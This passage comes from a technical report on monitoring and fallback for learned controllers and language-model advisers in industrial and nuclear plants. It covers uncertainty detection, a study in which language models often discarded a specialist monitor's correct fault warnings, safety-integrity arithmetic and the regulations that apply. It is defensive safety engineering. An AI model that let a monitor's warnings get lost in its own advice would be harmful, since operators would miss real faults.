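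Handovers also come at a bad time for the operator, because the learned controller gives up control when conditions are unusual. It may have been compensating for a fault for weeks, as in the tank with scale on its coil. An operator who takes over on day 49 sees a normal temperature, but the steam valve is almost fully open, so opening it further would add hardly any heat. The screen should therefore show how far each valve is from its limit, which reading caused the switch, what the fallback controller is doing and how much time remains.

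Frequent and rare handovers cause different problems. At the rates Zhang measured, an operator serving as the fallback would have run the power network in most test episodes. If handovers are very rare, operators get little practice running the plant by hand, so regular drills matter more.

### When stopping is itself hazardous

Locking the joints is a reasonable response for a robot arm on a bench, but many systems have no equivalent safe response. Disconnecting a power network leaves its customers without electricity. A nuclear reactor's fuel still produces roughly 6 or 7% of full power as heat just after shutdown, so cooling has to continue. In a chemical reactor whose reaction produces heat, stopping the stirrer or the coolant can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

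Such plants need a fallback that can run safely, usually at reduced load, for as long as a repair takes. Engineers also need to define the safe state separately for each stage of operation, because the right action in steady running may be wrong during start-up. Kim and colleagues simulated an aircraft that approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second before changing to hovering flight. The aircraft could not simply stop, so their method used a cautious setting at high speed and relaxed it as the aircraft slowed. The aircraft landed in about 10 seconds. With a fixed cautious setting it took 13.5 seconds, and with a fixed aggressive setting it crashed.

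Even the heated tank can be difficult to stop. Suppose the liquid turns solid below 60 °C. If a trip closes the steam valve but leaves the 20 °C feed running, the tank cools to 60 °C in about two minutes, and the contents may block the outlet. The trip must also stop the feed, so that the tank cools only slowly through its walls.

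## Language models as plant advisers

When a language model only advises operators, its mistakes affect the plant only if someone acts on them. But operators may also receive the output of the learned monitors that read the sensors through the language model. They then need to know when its advice is unreliable and whether its wording preserves the monitors' warnings.

### What language models do in plants now

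The clearest evidence comes from nuclear power. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. According to the article, the language models from the two suppliers it covers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, pass their output to people and are not involved in running the plant.

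Three industry bodies helped develop and validate Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants that went through a six-month pilot. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other finds records of similar past events at other plants. A troubleshooting assistant was still in development in August. World Nuclear News gives no figures for how often the answers are wrong.

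Search results are easier to check than advice. An engineer can open a procedure that an assistant cites, but if the assistant suggests that a sticking valve explains this morning's readings, there may be no document to consult, and the engineer has to judge the diagnosis itself. The troubleshooting assistant will probably shift NIVA partly from search towards advice.

Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in nuclear plants in the short or long term, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. However, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership with the US Department of Energy that aims to automate reactor control at national laboratories.

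CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies, describes a similar division across industry. It places language models mostly in business networks, sometimes working on data exported from the plant, and predictive models in the layers that sense, control and supervise the process. It also warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

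*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use language models to turn diagnostic outputs into ordinary sentences, but have done little to measure whether those sentences are faithful to the diagnosis.

### Which parts of the method carry over

The calibration tests and the rules for choosing a threshold carry over, with questions whose answers are known in place of labelled sensor data.

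Computing the uncertainty is harder for language models. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and mean-field variational inference would double that. A deep ensemble would require several full training runs on data that the supplier rarely shares. Many plants will also use a model through a supplier's interface, where they can see the text it produces but not its weights. Engineers therefore need substitutes that work on the text or treat only a small part of the model as uncertain.

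### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a softmax distribution. The entropy of these distributions is the uncertainty measure that needs the least computation, but it can rise because one answer can be worded in several ways, even when the answer itself is not uncertain. Entropy can also greatly understate uncertainty. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often answered multiple-choice questions in two to five tokens, giving each token a probability above 99.9% even when the answer was wrong.

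Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning instead. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computes it like this:

1. Ask the model the same question five times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Use a second, smaller model to group the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Take the share p_c of answers in each group and compute −Σ p_c log p_c.

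In one example from the small-model study, the correct answer was B. The model answered D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The answer shares were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, giving a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. This exceeded the threshold of 1.343 bits, so the software passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly. With five equally weighted samples, that threshold amounts to flagging any question that gets at least three different answers.

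*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose numerical representations are similar enough, which avoids checking every pair for logical implication. But a similarity score could put "open the bypass valve" and "close the bypass valve" in one group because they share most of their words. Plant engineers should test the grouping on such pairs.

Semantic entropy detects wrong answers well across a range of tasks, according to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), but it misses errors that the model repeats consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if a model is sampled five times and gives the same wrong answer each time, the entropy is zero. *The Confidence Manifold* measured the effect on questions about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC for telling them apart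 was only 0.58.

This weakness arises because five samples from a language model all use the same weights, whereas five dropout passes or ensemble members use different ones. The spread of those samples reflects the randomness of one network's output, so it is closer to a single classifier's entropy than to disagreement between plausible networks.

Document search can easily introduce consistent errors. If an assistant retrieves a superseded procedure with an old pressure limit, every sample repeats that limit and the semantic entropy is zero. Sampling the answer again does not check whether the search found the current procedure, so the assistant should also show the document's revision number and date.

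*How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses token-level uncertainty from a single answer to catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. That may work when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning, which gives many tokens to examine. It is less promising for two-token answers, on which token entropy failed in the small models.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. But the model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its output, and it need not match how often the model is right.

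In *InSituMeasure* (2026), one of the few tests on industrial material, image-capable models read gauges in industrial scenes. For most models and gauge types, few readings were both correct and given with high confidence. Some models gave wrong readings with high confidence, and some gave correct readings with too little confidence. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore let some wrong readings through and flag some correct ones.

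A plant's own data can improve a language model's confidence estimates. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on past questions whose answers someone has already marked right or wrong, with existing uncertainty scores among its inputs. Its probabilities were calibrated and ranked answers better than earlier methods did, although the best type of classifier varied with the task. A plant would have to mark a few hundred of its model's answers, and new equipment or rewritten procedures could undo the calibration, as changed conditions do with temperature scaling.

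### Small Bayesian adapters

An adapter changes a language model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation, the usual method, replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices and only they are trained. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they have 65,536 weights together, or 0.4% as many. That is few enough for variational inference or for several separately trained copies. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) cites examples of both, called BLoB and LoRA ensembles.

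A Bayesian adapter has a drawback similar to that of a last-layer Bayesian network. Its uncertainty covers only what the model learned from the plant's own examples, because every sample uses the same original weights and repeats most of their mistakes. The method also requires access to those weights, so it cannot be used with models that a supplier offers only through an interface. There appears to be no published test of Bayesian adapters on plant data.

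### Disagreement between models

Separately developed language models already exist, so a plant can compare their answers without training an ensemble. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) sample several answers from each model and measure how similar they are in meaning. They estimate epistemic uncertainty as the average similarity within models minus the average similarity between models. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.55. Repeatedly sampling any one model would not reveal this disagreement, because each model's own answers are consistent.

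The tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers. Adding this term to the ordinary sampling measure made it better at ranking answers by reliability and at choosing which ones to withhold. It helped most when a model repeated the same wrong answer.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. A second model reads the first model's answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token, without generating any text itself. A low probability flags the answer as possibly wrong.

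Both methods fail when the models share a mistake. This is likely when a misconception is widespread, because language models learn from much of the same public text. Models given the same superseded procedure may also all agree on the old limit. When the models disagree, the second model can be the one that is wrong, so the flag shows that somebody should check the answer but doesn't show which answer to use.

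### A language model above a specialist monitor

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested how language models combine their own diagnosis with a specialist's. The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulation, 25 in normal operation and 25 with each of five faults. Seven language models received a text summary of the 52 process variables and definitions of the possible faults. Each model diagnosed every run three times: once from the summary alone, once more with the same prompt to measure how often its answer changed when the prompt did not, and once with a sentence giving the specialist's diagnosis.

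The specialist was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on 300 other runs. Kim chose it partly because it made enough errors to give the language models something to correct.

| Source of the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the two separate diagnoses | 92.76% |

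The specialist's diagnosis raised the language models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, but the combination was still 5.9 points worse than the specialist alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). Ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Across all seven models, the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong in 295 cases, and the language model stayed wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the language model had been right and the specialist was wrong, the language model gave up its correct answer 15 times.

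The models differed greatly. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy, and the last two count the corrections each model accepted and the correct diagnoses it kept when the specialist was wrong.

| Model | Alone | With specialist | Corrections accepted | Own correct diagnoses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
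| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate on its own but the most accurate with the specialist, because it nearly always adopted the specialist's diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction. An engineer could not have predicted either behaviour from the models' accuracy alone.

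Changing the prompt did not fix the problem. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either, they lost only 6 correct diagnoses but missed 161 corrections, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. Also reminding them of their own earlier diagnosis increased the missed corrections to 215 and reduced accuracy to 72.2%. With a different specialist, a random forest that was 84.0% accurate, the combination reached 78.2%. More reasoning effort raised the accuracy of four models by 5.2 points when they worked alone, but only 2.2 points when they also had the specialist's diagnosis.

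### What the average accuracy hides

Kim's counts also make it possible to separate normal runs from runs with a fault, and the two give opposite results.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct on normal runs | Correct on runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 95.4% | 58.5% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 90.3% | 74.9% |
| Specialist alone | 44.0% | 91.2% |

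The specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, and the language models usually rejected these false alarms. Only one run in six (about 17%) was normal. At the same error rates, the combination would have been more accurate than the specialist if more than about 26% of the runs had been normal, as they would be in nearly any plant. The combination's 5.9-point deficit therefore depends on the mix of runs and on the specialist giving far too many false alarms.

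The result on real faults is more worrying. In at least 136 of the 140 missed corrections, the specialist had identified a real fault but the language model's final answer was still wrong. A specialist's warning can therefore get lost in the language model, even when adding that model makes the overall system look quieter and more sensible.

The language models were a useful check on this specialist's false alarms but added little when it misdiagnosed a real fault. It did so in 11 runs, and the seven language models, working alone, were right in only 5 of 77 attempts at those runs.

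Kim found no consistent benefit on bearings either. In 22 comparisons on two bearing datasets, the combination was clearly worse than the better single source in three, clearly better in one, and inconclusive in the other 18. On the Case Western recordings, giving the models the vibration frequencies that each type of damage produces reduced the rate at which they abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice, beyond ordinary variation, from 34.1% to 9.5%. On another dataset, a similar change to the text reduced missed faults from 48.3% to 0.6% but raised false alarms on healthy bearings from 26.1% to 87.5%.

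The specialist passed on only a label, with no measure of uncertainty. The prompt called this label a "case-specific prior" that was not physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it, and did not state the specialist's accuracy. Kim did not test whether a calibrated probability, or a flag for an unfamiliar input, would have helped the models decide when to accept the diagnosis. Such information might have helped if the 14 false alarms came with low confidence, but a model that ignores every correction could ignore a probability too. There appears to be no published test of whether a language model's final advice preserves the uncertainty it receives from a BNN or an ensemble.

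Until someone runs that test, the specialist's diagnosis and its uncertainty flag should appear directly on the operator's screen, next to the language model's explanation, so that a wrong explanation can't hide the warning, though it could still mislead the operator.

### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model applies the approach of language models to numbers. Its developers train it on a large collection of measurements from many fields, and it can then forecast a new series without further training. A plant could therefore use it to monitor a new machine that has no operating history, where a large gap between forecast and reading could indicate a fault.

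The results so far are mixed. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) tested one such model, MOMENT, on simulated jet engines. It recognized engines close to failure with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on how "close" was defined. An autoencoder trained on the engine data reached 0.93 to 0.98. On energy meters from buildings, two other foundation models detected artificial disturbances only slightly better than simple models, with AUROCs of 0.72 compared with 0.69 and 0.70. On a measure that gives more weight to false alarms when faults are rare, one of the simple models scored highest.

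Many of these models output a range of possible values as well as a forecast. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found systematic calibration errors that the usual averages tend to hide. Intervals that are too wide an hour ahead and too narrow a day ahead can still have the right coverage on average, so an engineer should check each forecast distance separately. Correcting the probabilities on the earliest 20% of forecasts improved calibration at individual distances in 62% of model-dataset combinations.

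Many recent models output only a fixed set of quantiles, which limits their use as alarms. For example, an alarm that makes a decision every minute and is allowed one false flag a day needs the 99.93% quantile. If the model's highest quantile is 99%, the engineer has to estimate the limit from the plant's own records.

Neither study tested whether a foundation model's uncertainty rises when a machine develops a fault or a process changes, because one measured only detection and the other only calibration. No test yet seems to cover both on records from a running plant.

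## What a safety assessor should ask for

A safety assessor decides how far a plant may rely on each protective system in arguing that a hazard is acceptably unlikely. If a supplier reports that an uncertainty detector caught 97.5% of unfamiliar faults, the assessor needs further evidence, which laboratory tests rarely provide, before using that figure to support a safety claim.

### How a protective function earns credit

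Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. Each time the equipment has to respond is called a demand. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades protective functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the average probability that the function fails on a demand if demands come no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if they come more often or the function acts continuously.

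| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a tank would overheat dangerously once every ten years without protection, and the plant can tolerate this once in 500 years. The protection then needs a factor of 50, which is in the SIL 1 band.

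A figure in the right band is not enough to earn the level. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, such as a worn valve that sticks, from systematic failures, such as a design error that produces the same wrong response whenever the same conditions return. Engineers estimate the rate of hardware failures from records. They control systematic failures mainly through how they specify, design and check the system, and the standard requires stricter methods at higher levels. If a network stays confident when a particular new fault occurs, that is a systematic failure, because it will do the same every time the fault occurs.

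### From detection rate to risk reduction

On the Case Western bearings, the mixed ensemble had a miss rate of 2.5% and the BNN 29.6%. If they missed dangerous cases at the same rates, the ensemble would reduce risk by a factor of 1 / 0.025 = 40, which is within the SIL 1 band, and the BNN by about 3.4, which is too little for any SIL. With the threshold that raised fewer false flags, the ensemble missed 10.9%, which would lower its factor to about 9, so the choice of threshold alone would take it out of the SIL 1 band.

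The detector is only one part of the protective function. If the detector fails on 2.5% of demands, the sensor on 1% and the valve on 2%, the whole function fails on about 5.5%. Its risk reduction factor is then about 18, compared with 40 for the detector alone.

Inside a control loop, demands may also be frequent. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once a month and the detector misses 2.5% of these mistakes. That leaves 0.3 dangerous events a year, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is more than three times the upper limit for SIL 1 even though the detector is no worse than before.

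### Why a laboratory rate is not a failure rate

An assessor needs results for each fault, because laboratory studies usually score detectors on windows of data, while safety calculations are based on demands. Suppose a test contains 40 faults with 1,000 windows each. One detector flags every window of 39 faults and none of the last, while another flags 97.5% of the windows of every fault. Both flag 97.5% of all windows, but if a single flag is enough to trigger the response, the first misses one fault in 40 and the second misses none.

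A test that weights every fault type equally will overstate protection if the plant's most common fault is the one the detector handles worst. Real demands also tend to come with other changes, such as a cold start, a worn machine or an unusual feedstock. Prediction intervals lost much of their coverage under the hard shifts in the engineering tests, so a rate measured during steady running is weak evidence of performance in abnormal conditions.

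Risk reductions multiply only if the protective functions fail independently. Suppose a trip fails on 1% of demands and a detector misses 2.5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.025% of demands, a combined risk reduction factor of 4,000. But if both read the same thermometer, and it has an unnoticed dangerous fault on 0.5% of demands, they fail together at least that often, so the combined factor is at most 200.

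### How many faults the test needs

If a detector catches all n faults in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a monitor misses none of n independent faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate, p, is about 3/n for large n. With no misses in 3,000 independent faults, the bound is about 0.1%. The table gives the number of independent faults needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is low enough.

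| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, no misses | Faults needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (edge of SIL 1) | 29 | 46 |
| 1% (edge of SIL 2) | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% (edge of SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% (edge of SIL 4) | 29,956 | 47,437 |

An observed miss rate of 2.5% corresponds to a factor of 40, but a small sample supports a much smaller claim. With one miss in 40 faults, the upper bound on the miss rate is 11.3%, which gives a factor of about 9. With ten misses in 400 faults, the upper bound is 4.2%, which gives a factor of about 24.

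Windows from the same fault are not independent trials. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the number of windows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of windows per fault and ρ is the correlation between their results. If a detector flags all 3,000 windows from 30 faults, with 100 windows each, that is equivalent to success in about 3,000/(1 + 99ρ) independent trials.

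| Correlation within a fault | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

When there are no misses, every test result is the same, so the assessor can't estimate the correlation from the test data. The safe choice is to count each fault once, which here leaves 30 trials.

Collecting real faults is slow. A site with 100 pumps that each develop a serious bearing fault every five years has 20 such faults a year. Observing 29 faults would take about a year and a half, and observing 299 would take 15 years. Artificial faults are quicker to produce, but the assessor then needs a reason to believe that the detector responds to them as it would to real ones. For a function that acts continuously, showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300,000 hours of operation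 without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on a single unit.

### International standards

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. According to its introduction, engineers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety if the model rests on a known scientific relationship and is transparent and sufficiently complete. This is hard where the physics is too complex for such a model. By that test, compatibility is much easier to show for an energy balance than for a vibration classifier.

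The introduction also warns that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The report's clauses on monitoring cover mechanisms that detect when to switch, supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, ensembles and diversity, drift, and feedback from incidents.

Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. The German project entry for part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists three uses within its scope: AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI tools for designing or checking safety functions. An uncertainty detector that can trip a plant falls under the first use, and a temperature switch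 that guards a learned controller falls under the second. Engineers would apply the specification alongside existing functional safety standards.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If a supplier claims to comply with TS 22440, the assessor should ask which part and which draft.

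### The nuclear regulators' position

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out principles shared by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States. It is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, though the NRC still cites it when describing its international work. Each regulator may reach its own decision on a given system.

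The regulators write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They add that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of their safety. The architecture around the AI may therefore have to provide the necessary integrity. For example, conventional software could limit the AI's outputs to a range in which every value is safe.

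A system needs more scrutiny the more harm its failure could do and the more independently it acts. If people can check an output before it takes effect, a robust checking process may be enough, even for an AI that helps plan the maintenance of safety systems. If there is no time to check, as with a learned control or protection algorithm, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

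The regulators suggest that operators may need displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. They also recommend considering automatic monitoring for drift, and deciding how operators take control from the AI and when they may give it back.

An AI without a safety role can still create demands on the protection system. In the regulators' example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine, the turbine trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put more strain on its safety systems. A detector that often stopped a plant because of false alarms could have a similar effect.

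### A nuclear comparison of uncertainty methods

The usual methods for estimating a model's uncertainty give different results even on well-measured reactor data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) compared them on SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. The models predicted the neutron flux along fuel assemblies from control rod positions and the location along the assembly. An ensemble, a Bayesian neural network and Monte Carlo dropout all followed the measurements closely, but the ensemble had the narrowest 95% intervals and dropout the widest. Wu and colleagues warn that the ensemble may understate uncertainty where the data varies strongly.

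In an artificial test with known true intervals, however, the ensemble was one of the two methods that came closest to them, while dropout's intervals hardly changed from one region to another. An assessor therefore can't judge a method by the width of its intervals. The reactor comparison doesn't report how often the intervals contained the true value. Past operating cycles also covered only about 100 mm of the control rods' 600 mm range, so good results on another past cycle would not show how the intervals behave over the rest of that range.

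Wu and colleagues, who include an NRC staff member, note that few quantitative measures exist for validating machine-learning models. They propose checking three properties, which would also serve as acceptance criteria for a virtual sensor. The sensor's uncertainty intervals should contain the stated share of true values, be no wider than that requires, and become wide outside the training range.

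### Government guidance on plant AI

In voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its eight partner agencies advise plant owners to learn in which states an AI system fails, what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. A supplier who can't answer the last question has probably tested only on a balanced dataset.

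The agencies also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs and setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Existing safety procedures should cover the AI's failure states and include instructions for bypassing or replacing it. Testing should start on separate equipment and reach the running plant last. Vendors that find signs that their AI can give improper advice should tell customers. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

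### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these documents with the force of law, but its main rules for plant AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system the provider intends only for performance optimisation, automation or user assistance does not fulfil a safety function.

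Safety components count as high-risk in two main situations. The first is in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The high-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. The second is in products that need outside assessment under EU product law, where the rules apply from 2 August 2028. A monitor in a steel mill is not in the first group, but it could fall under product law, for example as part of pressure equipment. AI in machinery is to get equivalent requirements through the EU's machinery regulation, also by 2 August 2028. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of what is and is not high-risk.

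The high-risk rules, once they apply, require risk management, automatic logging, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness suited to the system's purpose. They do not prescribe an uncertainty method. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

A provider that lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A provider that redesigns or retrains a monitor after that date should check whether the change ends this exemption.

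Under this definition, a supplier who presents a detector as an efficiency tool may avoid the high-risk rules, but can't then ask an assessor to count it as protection. A virtual sensor presented as an efficiency tool may still fall under the rules if a wrong value could endanger people.

### The evidence to request

None of these documents gives a pass mark for an uncertainty detector, so the assessor has to decide what evidence would be convincing for the particular plant.

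| Evidence | What the supplier should provide | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Permitted ranges and combinations of inputs for start-up, steady running and shutdown, and the response outside them | Limits on single inputs only |
| Shift tests | A separate result for sensor drift, sensor replacement, new faults, new loads, ageing and changed feedstock | One average over all changes |
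| Missed detections | Missed faults out of the number of independent faults, with an upper bound | Share of windows caught |
| Alarm load | False alarms per day over months of normal running, including start-ups | False-flag rate from a balanced test set |
| Independence | A list of the sensors, software, power supplies and training data that the detector shares with other protection | Two detectors trained on the same recordings counted as two layers |
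| Response time | Longest measured time from the start of a fault to a safe state, next to the time the hazard allows | Computing time alone |
| Retesting triggers | Specific events that suspend the safety claim | A yearly review without criteria |

All results should come from the same version of the detector, with the same weights, threshold and persistence rule. Otherwise a supplier could report the missed-detection rate from a sensitive setting and the alarm load from a less sensitive one. The assessor should also choose some of the withheld faults and operating conditions, and keep them from the supplier until the design is final.

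The detector needs retesting after retraining, a change of threshold, a sensor replacement, a major overhaul or operation outside the tested conditions. A missed fault or a lasting rise in alarms should also trigger a retest. During the retest, the plant needs enough other protection to run without the detector, or it has to reduce load.

### Safety credit or operator support

The main argument against safety credit is that nobody can quantify how often the detector will fail. The nuclear regulators take this position on AI components in general. Tests on known faults can bound the failure rate only if future faults resemble those tested, and plant operators want uncertainty detectors largely for faults that nobody has recorded. Retraining also changes the detector, so earlier tests may no longer apply. On this view, the detector can warn operators or prompt an early inspection, but the safety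 calculation should give it no credit (a factor of 1).

The case for crediting an AI detector with risk reduction is strongest where no instrument measures the hazard directly and the alternative is no automatic warning at all. Plants already commonly claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an operator's response to an alarm, although people are unpredictable too. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, also allows a factor of up to 10 for an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the full requirements for a safety system. A similar claim for a detector would need a test on as few as 29 independent faults, with none missed. TS 22440 is being written to include requirements for AI inside safety functions, so its drafters evidently expect some to be used there. Even the nuclear regulators accept that a failure may be tolerable where the safety benefit clearly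 outweighs the risk, and that better ways to verify AI may emerge.

At present, the objection is more convincing for any claim at SIL 1 or above. A risk reduction factor below 10 could be defensible for a fixed version of a detector that has its own sensor, monitors slow and well-understood faults, and has caught enough of them in the plant itself. None of the bearing, gearbox or engine studies provides close to that much evidence.

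A plant can still benefit from the detector without claiming credit for it if the detector can act only in the safer direction. The detector may call for an inspection or hand control to the fallback early, but it can't block or delay a trip. If it misses a fault, the plant still has its existing protection, provided nobody has weakened it. A plant that inspects its bearings less often because the detector has raised no alarms is already taking credit for the detector, even if it claims none in its safety documents.
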